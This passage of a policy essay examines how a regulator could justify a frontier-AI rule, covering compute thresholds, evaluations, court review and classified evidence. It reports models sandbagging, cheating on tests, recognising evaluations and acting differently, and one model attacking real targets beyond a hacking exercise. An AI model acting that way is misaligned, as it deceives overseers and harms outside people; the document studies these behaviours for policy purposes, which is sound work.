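To defend this rule, the agency would have to assemble at least five kinds of material:

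- capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to show that models above the threshold could cause serious harm;
- incident reports, to show what has already gone wrong;
- system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, to show what companies already do;
- estimates of what compliance would cost;
- an analysis of alternatives, above all a trigger based on a model's abilities instead of the computation used to train it.

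A success in a capability evaluation is usually strong evidence. If a model breaks into a realistic simulated network, it has the skill to do so. A failure is weaker evidence because the model may have underperformed deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have observed this behavior, called sandbagging, in experiments. A success can also mislead if the model cheated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses a monitor to detect cheating in its tests but warns that it may miss some attempts. In one hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. An agency would therefore need transcripts of the tests as well as scores.

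Tests of how models behave are more fragile than tests of what they can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, such as multiple-choice or open-ended.

Incident reports avoid some of these problems because the consequences are real. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked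 in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

An agency could cite this incident as good evidence that frameworks should cover such behaviour, but it could not use nine in 43 to estimate how often the public would encounter it, because ordinary users do not get Mythos 5 without safeguards. Voluntary reports can also mislead, because a company with careful monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The hypothetical rule's reporting duty would give the agency better evidence for revising the rule.

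System cards contain much of the detailed public information about frontier models, but the company selling the model chooses the tests and writes the account. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), points out that the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

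Independent checks on such documents are only beginning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception and manipulation. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work. The resulting reports should be better evidence than a system card, but both groups have access only because OpenAI agreed to it. An agency that wanted to rely on such work for every developer would need a legal right of access.

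Compliance costs are hard to check from outside. Only the developers know what they spend on testing and how much a delayed release would cost them, and they have an incentive to overestimate. The agency could ask for staff hours and computing use instead of a single total. It should also count only what the rule adds to the testing developers already do.

### Computation or capability?

De Mooy explains that a compute threshold is attractive because officials can measure compute and a developer can tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. But compute is only an input to a model's capability. A developer can structure training to stay below the threshold, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

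A capability trigger would target the danger directly by covering, for example, any model that could carry out a specified kind of cyberattack without expert help. But the developer would learn only after training whether the rule applied, and a model that deliberately underperformed in testing would escape it. De Mooy would keep computation as an administrative screen and add dangerous-capability tests, checks for later changes to the model, and a power to update the criteria. Bommasani and colleagues similarly regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

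The agency would also have to explain why it chose 10²⁶ over nearby figures, such as the 10²⁵ used in the European Union's AI Act. A good record would show which models each threshold covers, what those models can do, and how many smaller developers the lower threshold would bring in.

### When a model recognises the test

A safety test is useful to a regulator only if the model behaves similarly outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large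 US companies scored higher than its predecessors. The figures depend on which questions the researchers asked and which models had produced the real-use transcripts.

Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal whether the model recognizes that it is being evaluated. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

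It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Adding one line to tell Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1.

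In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. *SayDo* nevertheless reports that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid after deciding that this was probably what the test required.

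*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the opposite direction. It compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted its performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting it in opposite directions.

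A regulator therefore cannot simply assume that models look safer in tests than they are. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a way to work out which conclusions are still justified. They define the evaluation differential, ED, as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it does so in no more than 10% of real use. Suppose other evidence suggests that ED is −20 points. The real rate is then 5 − (−20), or 25%, and a model that appeared to meet the limit comfortably is far above it.

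More tests of the same kind would not reveal that a model behaves differently in real use. Averaging results from the two settings with equal weight would not reveal it either. A model that behaves safely in every test and never in real use would average 50%, the same as a model that behaves safely half the time in both. The agency would have to measure each setting separately, which it could not do for some dangerous tasks because they exist only as tests.

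A claim that a model can write a working cyberattack holds up well because the model has done it, but a claim that a model deceives users less than 10% of the time may not hold up at all. The hypothetical rule would be easier to defend if the agency justified it mainly by what models can do, and used the doubts about their behaviour as a reason to require continued checks after release.

### Three significant comments

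Suppose a university researcher sends in the following comment, with test results from before and after the extra training:

> A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations falls below your threshold. If its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total is still only 8.2 × 10²⁵, but the model can match the covered models on your own hacking tests.

The agency could correctly reply that 10²⁶ is a widely recognised threshold and easy to administer, but that does not explain why a model with the same abilities should be exempt from the rule. The agency could also promise to count the extra training towards the total, but the model in the example would still be below the threshold.

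To reply adequately, the agency would have to examine the researcher's results, concede that computation is only a screen, and address the capable smaller models that the screen misses. It might require developers to notify it when a smaller model reaches specified scores in hacking or biology. Or it might leave smaller models out for now and set a date to reconsider, if it could show that few of them have these abilities. The agency would be wise to include the capability trigger in its original proposal. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so an agency that adds a new trigger at the end may have to take comments again.

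A second comment, from a safety research group, attacks the tests themselves:

> Your rule measures how models behave when they know someone is testing them. A developer could meet every requirement and still release a model that deceives its users.

The agency would do better to concede the point than to appeal only to its expertise or argue that errors average out over thousands of tests. The two imaginary models that both score 50% show why the averaging argument is wrong. The rule would no longer treat passing a test as sufficient evidence of safety. It would require developers to report how often a model recognised the tests, repeat important tests in more than one format and compare the results with records of ordinary use.

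Outside evaluators might also need to examine a model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. The agency would still have to explain why imperfect tests are worth their cost. It could cite failures these tests have exposed, including the UK AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning appears to treat the situation as simulated.

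The third comment comes from a former employee of a developer:

> The duties begin at public release, but companies use their strongest models internally before then to write code and do safety research. A model could sabotage this work before your rule applied.

This may be the hardest of the three to dismiss, because researchers already study the problem and the agency could hardly claim that nobody knows how to check. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as assistants inside an AI laboratory, although the models' awareness of being tested limited what the results could show. Apollo's work at OpenAI covers internal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment among the company's methods.

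If the statute covers only released models, the agency could quote it to answer the objection that the rule omits internal use. Without quoting such language, replying that "internal use is outside the scope of this rule" merely restates the objection. The agency could start the duties when a company first puts a model to substantial internal use. It could also postpone them, for example because fewer people have access at that stage and it wants a year of reports before deciding what to require. Courts generally allow agencies to address a large problem in stages if they explain where the first stage stops.

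The agency's replies also have to be consistent with each other. If it adds a capability trigger to satisfy the university researcher but tells the safety group that tests are unreliable, a challenger will quote one reply against the other. The agency can reconcile them by explaining that the trigger depends on what a model can do, and that succeeding at a task is good evidence of that, while its doubts are about tests of how a model tends to behave. A model could still avoid the trigger by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, which is a reason to keep the compute threshold as well.

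### Would the rule survive *State Farm*?

The agency would first have to show that it relied only on factors Congress meant it to consider. The hypothetical statute mentions catastrophic risk and cost. If officials wrote that they chose the 10²⁶ threshold to help American developers outsell Chinese ones, a challenger would ask where the statute allows that. An explanation based on which models are dangerous and what smaller companies can afford would be much easier to defend in court.

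The rule is most vulnerable to the claim that the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem. If it doesn't account for either post-training or internal use, it could leave out models as dangerous as the ones it covers. The agency does not have to resolve either issue as a judge would, but ignoring one or giving a stock reply could lead a court to reject the rule, as happened to NHTSA when it failed to discuss airbags.

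The agency's explanation must also fit the evidence. The agency could write that a developer who tests a model, plans its response and reports failures is more likely to catch a serious danger than one who does none of this. It could not credibly write that a model that passes its tests is safe, because the record would contain many studies of models recognizing when they are being tested.

Finally, a court would be unlikely to strike down the basic requirements as implausible, especially since leading developers already have their own frameworks. The precise number is easier to challenge, but judges usually accept some arbitrariness in a numerical line if the agency shows that it falls within a reasonable range. The rule would probably survive if the agency gave the fuller replies, but with the stock replies it would probably fail even if the policy itself were sound.

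### Evidence the agency cannot publish

Some of the best evidence for a frontier model rule might be classified, protected as a trade secret, or dangerous to publish. Agencies and courts have several ways to use such material, but all of them leave outsiders worse off than full disclosure would.

| Device | Who sees the evidence | What it costs an outside commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential part of the agency's file | Officials and the company that supplied it | Cannot check data or methods before the agency decides |
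| Sealed court filing | The judge and, if the court permits, lawyers or experts for the parties | Must be a party to a lawsuit, after the rule is final |
| Private inspection by judges | The judge and the government | Cannot rebut the evidence at all |
| Unclassified summary | Everyone | Learns the conclusion but cannot test how the agency reached it |

A developer might regard the amount of computation used to develop a model, or the design of its safeguards, as a trade secret. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so agencies usually put a redacted version of the document in the public file and keep the original in a confidential one. If someone sues, the agency can file the original under seal, and the judge can let the challenger's lawyers read it on condition that they do not show it to their clients. This helps a rival developer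 with a legal team but does little for an academic who might have spotted a flawed measurement during the comment period, as the engineer Ralph Striker did with EPA's cement tests once he had the details. Publishing combined figures for the whole industry would protect individual companies and still give commenters something to check.

#### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

Classified evidence raises a harder problem, because the government may show it to a judge and withhold it from the other side. The D.C. Circuit considered what the government owes a company in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy restricts. The committee, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, investigated, and President Obama ordered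 Ralls to sell, although nobody had shown the company the evidence.

The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that it did not bar a claim that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence behind the decision and a chance to rebut that evidence, but not to the classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms were a danger.

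*Ralls* would help a developer if the government restricted one of its models by name and the restriction deprived it of property. It would help much less with the hypothetical rule, because the Constitution does not normally guarantee individual hearings to the many people a general rule affects. Outside researchers and campaigners would have no property at stake either way, so their access to the record would depend on section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act and the *Portland Cement* doctrine.

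#### TikTok and the public record

In 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese-controlled owner of TikTok, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app or lose access to the US market. When TikTok challenged the law, the government filed classified material and gave the company only a redacted version. TikTok tried to keep the classified material out of the case. Lawfare reports that the company asked, as an alternative, for a special master, a court-appointed official who could reduce the unfairness of submissions TikTok could not see.

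In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit accepted the classified filing but upheld the law solely on the public filings. It refused to appoint the special master because the case was already resolved. In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law "based on the public record," as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025) recounts. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns."

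An AI regulator should assemble a public case that can stand without the classified one. This was easier in the TikTok case because the courts were reviewing a statute, so Congress did not have to compile an administrative record, and because the company had already negotiated with the government for years. By its own count, TikTok had held at least 14 meetings or calls with officials and made nine written presentations. An agency whose main proof was a classified hacking test might have far less evidence it could make public. The TikTok rulings did not settle whether judges may rely on evidence that the losing side has never seen, though the D.C. Circuit has allowed this in other cases, including challenges to terrorist designations.

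Congress could write the procedure into an AI statute. In 2024 it did so for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon must justify including each company on the unclassified part of the list, and in court it may show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

#### Dangerous but unclassified

Some hazardous information is neither classified nor a trade secret. A private laboratory might discover a jailbreak that makes a model give useful help with a biological weapon. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and the laboratory may not regard its finding as a trade secret. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Navy could not use a freedom of information exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State, despite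 the obvious security concern. A statute for frontier AI should therefore specify which hazardous details the agency may withhold.

It should also require a useful summary of anything withheld. De Mooy proposes that developers receive a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. For a jailbreak, a public version could give the number of successful attempts, the skill of the testers and the help that other available models provided, without printing the prompt. Those facts would have covered much of what Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about in June 2026.

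## Does having to defend a record make rules better?

An agency would have to do a great deal of work to assemble the evidence and replies for a frontier model rule. Supporters of hard-look review think this work gives officials information they lack, makes them test their reasoning and restrains favouritism. They also think it lets the public see the grounds for a decision and makes a rule harder to reverse without good reasons.

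Some of these claims about cause and effect may be true and others false. All are hard to test because researchers cannot run the same rulemaking twice, once with the threat of a lawsuit and once without. They have to rely on what they can count, such as comments, edits and court victories.

### Information from commenters

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Libgober and Rashin, in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read and classified comments on financial rules and found that the vast majority simply supplied information.

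Agencies also change their rules after hearing from the public. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined 12 rules with large economic effects, on which commenters raised 708 issues. Agencies made changes on 42% of these issues. They made changes on more than half of the issues where commenters only wanted clearer wording, but on 38% of those where commenters wanted a substantive change.

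A change that follows a comment may have another cause. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) divided EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and compared the proposed and final versions. The sample included 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings. EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. But a contentious rule may attract both more comments and more rewriting. Within a single rule, heavily discussed obligations had 1.54 times the odds of revision, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be zero. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

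EPA revised obligations that drew supportive comments about as often as those that drew opposing comments. This could mean that officials weigh the arguments rather than the number of commenters on each side, or that comments make little difference.

Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. The study covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and, according to Tran and colleagues, finds that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments to make their records easier to defend while keeping control of the policy. A citation in the final rule is therefore poor evidence that a comment influenced it. The duty to respond may still be useful, since an agency that rejects a bad suggestion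 and explains why has done what the law asks, and about a third of citations did accompany a change.

Tran and colleagues also studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. About 42% of all research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, so commenters can bring an agency recent findings, though the agency could find published papers itself. It mostly lacks developers' unpublished test results, and inviting comments does not oblige companies to disclose them.

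### Testing the agency's reasoning

The prospect of a lawsuit may improve a decision before anyone sues. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson, 2006) describes several versions of this argument. Experts can be overconfident or have tunnel vision, and having to persuade an outsider may correct these faults. The need for a defensible record may also give a say to staff from other professions whom a small group of specialists would otherwise ignore.

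Workplace safety rules show review working both well and badly. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) limit on lead in workplace air, 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The court followed the agency's reasoning from the medical evidence to that figure and upheld it, but found too little evidence that certain industries could meet it. OSHA addressed that gap in later rules, and in 1991 the court upheld most of the results.

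The next year another appeals court struck down an OSHA rule that set limits for 428 air contaminants at once. The judges rightly complained that, for most of the contaminants, OSHA had cited a few studies without explaining why they justified the particular limit. The court acknowledged that OSHA lacked the resources to analyse all 428 in detail, but insisted that the statute required it to do so. The decision invalidated even the limits that OSHA could have justified.

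Scholars disagree even about individual cases. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down a ban on asbestos products. It held that EPA had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives and called the agency's treatment of costs "cavalier." Law professor Cass Sunstein thought the court made mistakes but was right to stop EPA from relying on unjustified assumptions. Law professor Thomas McGarity replied that the judges lacked the expertise to criticize EPA so confidently and "almost certainly got it wrong."

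A court reviewing a frontier model rule could usefully ask why the agency chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations over a lower one. But if the court demanded a separate estimate of catastrophic risk for every covered model, it might be asking for something no agency could produce.

More fundamentally, critics object that officials may decide first and have lawyers write the reasons afterwards. The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote that agencies dress their guesses in "multi-layered costumes of technocratic rationality." Love's finding that agencies cite comments to protect themselves in court is consistent with this objection. Even some supporters of hard-look review concede that officials sometimes decide first, though they consider such cases exceptional.

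### Costly explanations as a signal

Stephenson argues that review could be useful even if the critics are right that judges cannot understand the science and that agency lawyers can justify almost anything. A thorough explanation still takes staff time that the agency could have spent on something else. A judge can therefore infer how much the agency values the policy from its willingness to spend that time.

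Suppose preparing a convincing record takes an agency 10 units of effort. One rule would be worth 15 units of effort to the agency if a court upheld it, and another would be worth 4. The agency will prepare a record for the first rule but not the second. A judge who cannot assess either rule can still infer that the agency values the one with the convincing record at more than 10 units. Economists have explained some advertising in a similar way. Customers may learn little about a product from an expensive campaign, but they can infer that the company expects them to come back.

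The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the quality of an explanation roughly reflects the effort that went into it. Stephenson uses "quality" to mean superficial features such as detail, polish and length. Language models weaken this assumption because they make long, polished documents easy to produce. Original experiments, outside evaluations and months of access to a developer's systems would remain hard to obtain, so judges might do better to look for those than to rely on length.

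The second assumption is that when an agency values a policy highly, the court would usually find it beneficial too. This is plausible for an agency trying to prevent serious accidents. It is much less plausible if officials want to punish a critic or help a favoured company. They might also put great effort into the record, and the court can infer from that effort how strongly the government wants the policy, but not why.

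### Restraining favouritism

A duty to give reasons should make it harder for officials to favour a company despite contrary evidence. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wagner, 2012) tested a related idea, that courts protect the public from rules written to suit industry. It covered all 90 EPA rules on toxic air emissions from industrial plants, such as coke ovens and boat manufacturers. Only seven (8%) reached a final judgment in the appeals court.

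Environmental groups brought six of the seven cases and won nearly all their challenges, so review did catch serious failures. But eight of the ten legal points they won concerned EPA's reading of the statute, and only two concerned matters such as fact-finding or explanation. Most of the benefit came from judges enforcing limits Congress had set, which they could have done without hard-look review of the agency's evidence.

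The 83 rules that never reached a court decision matter at least as much. Public interest groups had not commented on about half of them. Wagner warns that some may have been just as defective, and that companies can use the threat of a lawsuit to win concessions before a rule is final. A reviewable record does little to prevent favouritism if only the favoured company can afford to use it.

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined how the SEC responded to comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022. The agency responded more to higher-quality comments, but it did not respond more to committee chairs and members of the majority party, who have more power over it. This is encouraging, although powerful members may have applied pressure in private, where the study could not detect it.

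The Anthropic litigation is the most direct AI example. Judge Lin found the Pentagon's stated reasons pretextual, which she could not have done without a reviewable decision and a file to compare them with. But her retaliation finding rested on the Constitution, which would apply even without the APA.

### Public reasons and later reversals

Review makes the government's grounds visible because an agency must produce a record to defend it in court. Even a justification written after the decision gives outsiders something to check. If it relies on a faulty test, an engineer can say so, as Ralph Striker did about the cement plant. Opponents can also look for contradictions if it leaves out the real reason.

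The claim about reversals rests more on individual cases, such as the airbag case and the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Regents*, than on statistics. In *Regents*, the Department of Homeland Security had tried to end a programme that prevented the deportation of about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children. Nobody disputed that the department could end the programme, but five justices found that it had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the programme. The programme therefore survived, although the department could try again with better reasons.

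A developer planning several years of safety work might welcome this kind of stability, which the AI Diffusion rule lacked. But bad or outdated rules get the same protection, so an agency that wanted to replace an obsolete compute threshold would have to build a record for the replacement.

### What changes after an agency loses

A court victory improves policy only if the agency then makes a better decision. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott tracked cases that courts had sent back to federal agencies (*To the Chevron Station*, 1990). Challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them, which is a substantial effect, but in most cases the agency ended up with much the same policy. The 40% figure also does not measure whether the changes made policy better.

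Court review did less to improve air toxics rules. Wagner found that EPA did not reissue most of the rules that courts had cancelled, and that it ignored some rulings or interpreted them narrowly. An environmental group could therefore persuade a court that an emission limit was too weak and end up with no federal limit. Similarly, a court that cancelled a weak AI testing rule might leave developers with no duty to test. Remand without vacatur would avoid that gap by keeping the rule in force while the agency fixes it, but the agency would be under less pressure to finish.

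Win rates are the most common statistic in this debate, but they vary greatly depending on what researchers count. Wagner collects several of the older figures. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covers agencies' readings of statutes, not their evidence. For the most recent period, *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits of all kinds.

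| Decisions counted | Period | How the government did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges to all federal agencies | 1965 | Won 55% | Schuck and Elliott, in Wagner |
| Challenges to all federal agencies | 1975 | Won 61% | Schuck and Elliott, in Wagner |
| Challenges to all federal agencies | 1984–85 | Won 76.6% | Schuck and Elliott, in Wagner |
| 111 appeals over EPA rules | 1991–99 | Won 53% | Wagner |
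| 69 EPA cases in the D.C. Circuit, mostly about rules | 1993–2000 | Won 33% | Wagner |
| 1,558 agency readings of statutes | 2003–13 | Won 71% | *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* |
| More than 400 suits against the Trump administration | 2025–26 | Lost nearly twice as often as it won | Bayles |

Many of the recent suits concerned constitutional rights, spending or immigration, and the government did better when it appealed, so its losses do not mean that hard-look review has become twice as strict. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) offers a narrower count. It lists cases in which judges found the government's conduct arbitrary and capricious, and the total rose from 52 in mid-September 2025 to 68 by November 20. This count does not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of cases in which judges considered and rejected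 that charge.

Even a perfect count of an agency's court wins would be a poor measure of the quality of its rules. An agency might win 90% of its cases because it reasons carefully, because judges are lenient, or because it avoids any rule that someone might challenge.

### Are judges competent and impartial?

Few judges have any training in computer science, and most would be poorly suited to designing a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) describes how courts must hold expert agencies to account without having the agencies' expertise or becoming amateur policymakers.

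The usual reply is that judges review the agency's explanation and leave the scientific questions to the agency. The justices in the airbag case did not need engineering knowledge to see that NHTSA had failed to discuss airbags. A judge could also notice that an AI regulator had ignored a comment about internal use, or had called its tests reliable in one paragraph and unreliable in another.

This reply has limits, because deciding whether an explanation is adequate often requires some technical judgement. A judge can't decide whether a comment is significant without understanding what would follow if the commenter were right. The justices split over such a question in *Ohio v. EPA*. A dispute about whether a model's awareness of testing undermines a particular safety score could be just as difficult. Judges who try to study the evidence closely may also take a long time. In *Sierra Club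 v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit devoted about 45 pages of a 110-page opinion to EPA's evidence and arguments before upholding a rule on coal power plants.

In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule argue that courts should ask less of agencies than they do under hard look review. A lighter standard would reduce the risk of judicial error, but judges would also overlook more bad reasoning.

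Judges' politics are a separate problem from their competence. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined appeals court votes from 1996 to 2006 on whether decisions by EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were arbitrary (*The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, 2008). Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to uphold liberal decisions, and Republican appointees conservative ones. The gap widened when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. This pattern should not appear if judges were assessing only the quality of the agencies' explanations. It gives some empirical support to McGarity's warning that judges can use hard-look review to destroy programmes they dislike.

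Two more recent counts give mixed results, and neither isolates hard-look review. An analysis by political scientist Adam Bonica found that the Trump administration lost 72% of rulings by Republican-appointed judges and 80% of those by Democratic appointees, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump’s Stunning Streak of Losses in Lower Courts*. The eight-point gap suggests that party made only a modest difference. But a New York Times count cited in Raw Story's *Experts in awe as Trump racks up 'remarkable' record of court smackdowns* found that Trump's own appointees to the appeals courts sided with the administration in 133 of 145 rulings (92%).

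*Loper Bright*, which ended *Chevron* deference, has revived this debate. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* reported in June 2026 that commentators increasingly thought the ruling had changed outcomes less than expected. In October, the Center's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* argued that the ruling had nevertheless moved a great deal of power to judges at a time of growing activism. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026) replied that the data "hardly suggests a massive shift." An AI regulator with a clear statute would be less affected by *Loper Bright*, but judges would still disagree about whether its reasons were good enough.

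### Who wants a reviewable process for AI?

The argument about favouritism has attracted the most support in AI policy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on AI policy in June 2026, days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, and that he also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection, but Amodei was also asking for a power the government could use against his company.

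Rozenshtein wants Congress to create "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government is going to switch models on and off. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, makes a similar complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He had argued that the June executive order was really creating an involuntary licensing system, and he thought events had proved him right. He wrote that now "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed," including the administration. His point is mainly about predictability, since companies cannot meet safety standards that have not been set.

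The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse. It imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. It would still let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the president used, which would close the gap left by the export-control exemption.

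The center does not ask for notice and comment, and court access does not depend on it. Congress could require officials to give a developer written reasons for restricting its model and let a judge review them, as the APA already does for many orders to a single company. Clear standards are harder to get without notice and comment. An agency's binding criteria for releasing frontier models would normally count as a rule, so the agency would have to take comments on them unless an exemption applied. Congress could avoid that step by writing the criteria into the statute, but it would then have to amend the law whenever they went out of date.

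## Can a regulator meet the standard when evidence of danger is thin?

Criteria for restricting a frontier model would have to cover disasters that have not happened yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may impose ineffective or even harmful rules if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

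The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. The report finds robust evidence about AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The evidence can also improve quickly. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues summarised the 2025 edition as placing AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. An agency that started a rule on hacking then would have had a much stronger record a year later.

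*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their controls. This approach does not settle how much evidence an agency needs before it first acts.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should have to meet a high evidentiary standard (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). The statement appeared days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. The researchers warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risks, and noted that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds then in use.

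They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. If a novice can find the same dangerous instructions through an ordinary search, restricting the model burdens its users and prevents little harm. They also propose a blueprint that sets out in advance how policy should respond to possible developments, such as a specific model capability. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does.

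Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard favours inaction because the existing evidence is skewed. Companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

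Casper and his co-authors also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research in order to delay regulation. They criticise the 2024 statement for not disclosing the business affiliations of five of its 17 signatories. That complaint is fair, but it does not show that the argument for a high standard is wrong.

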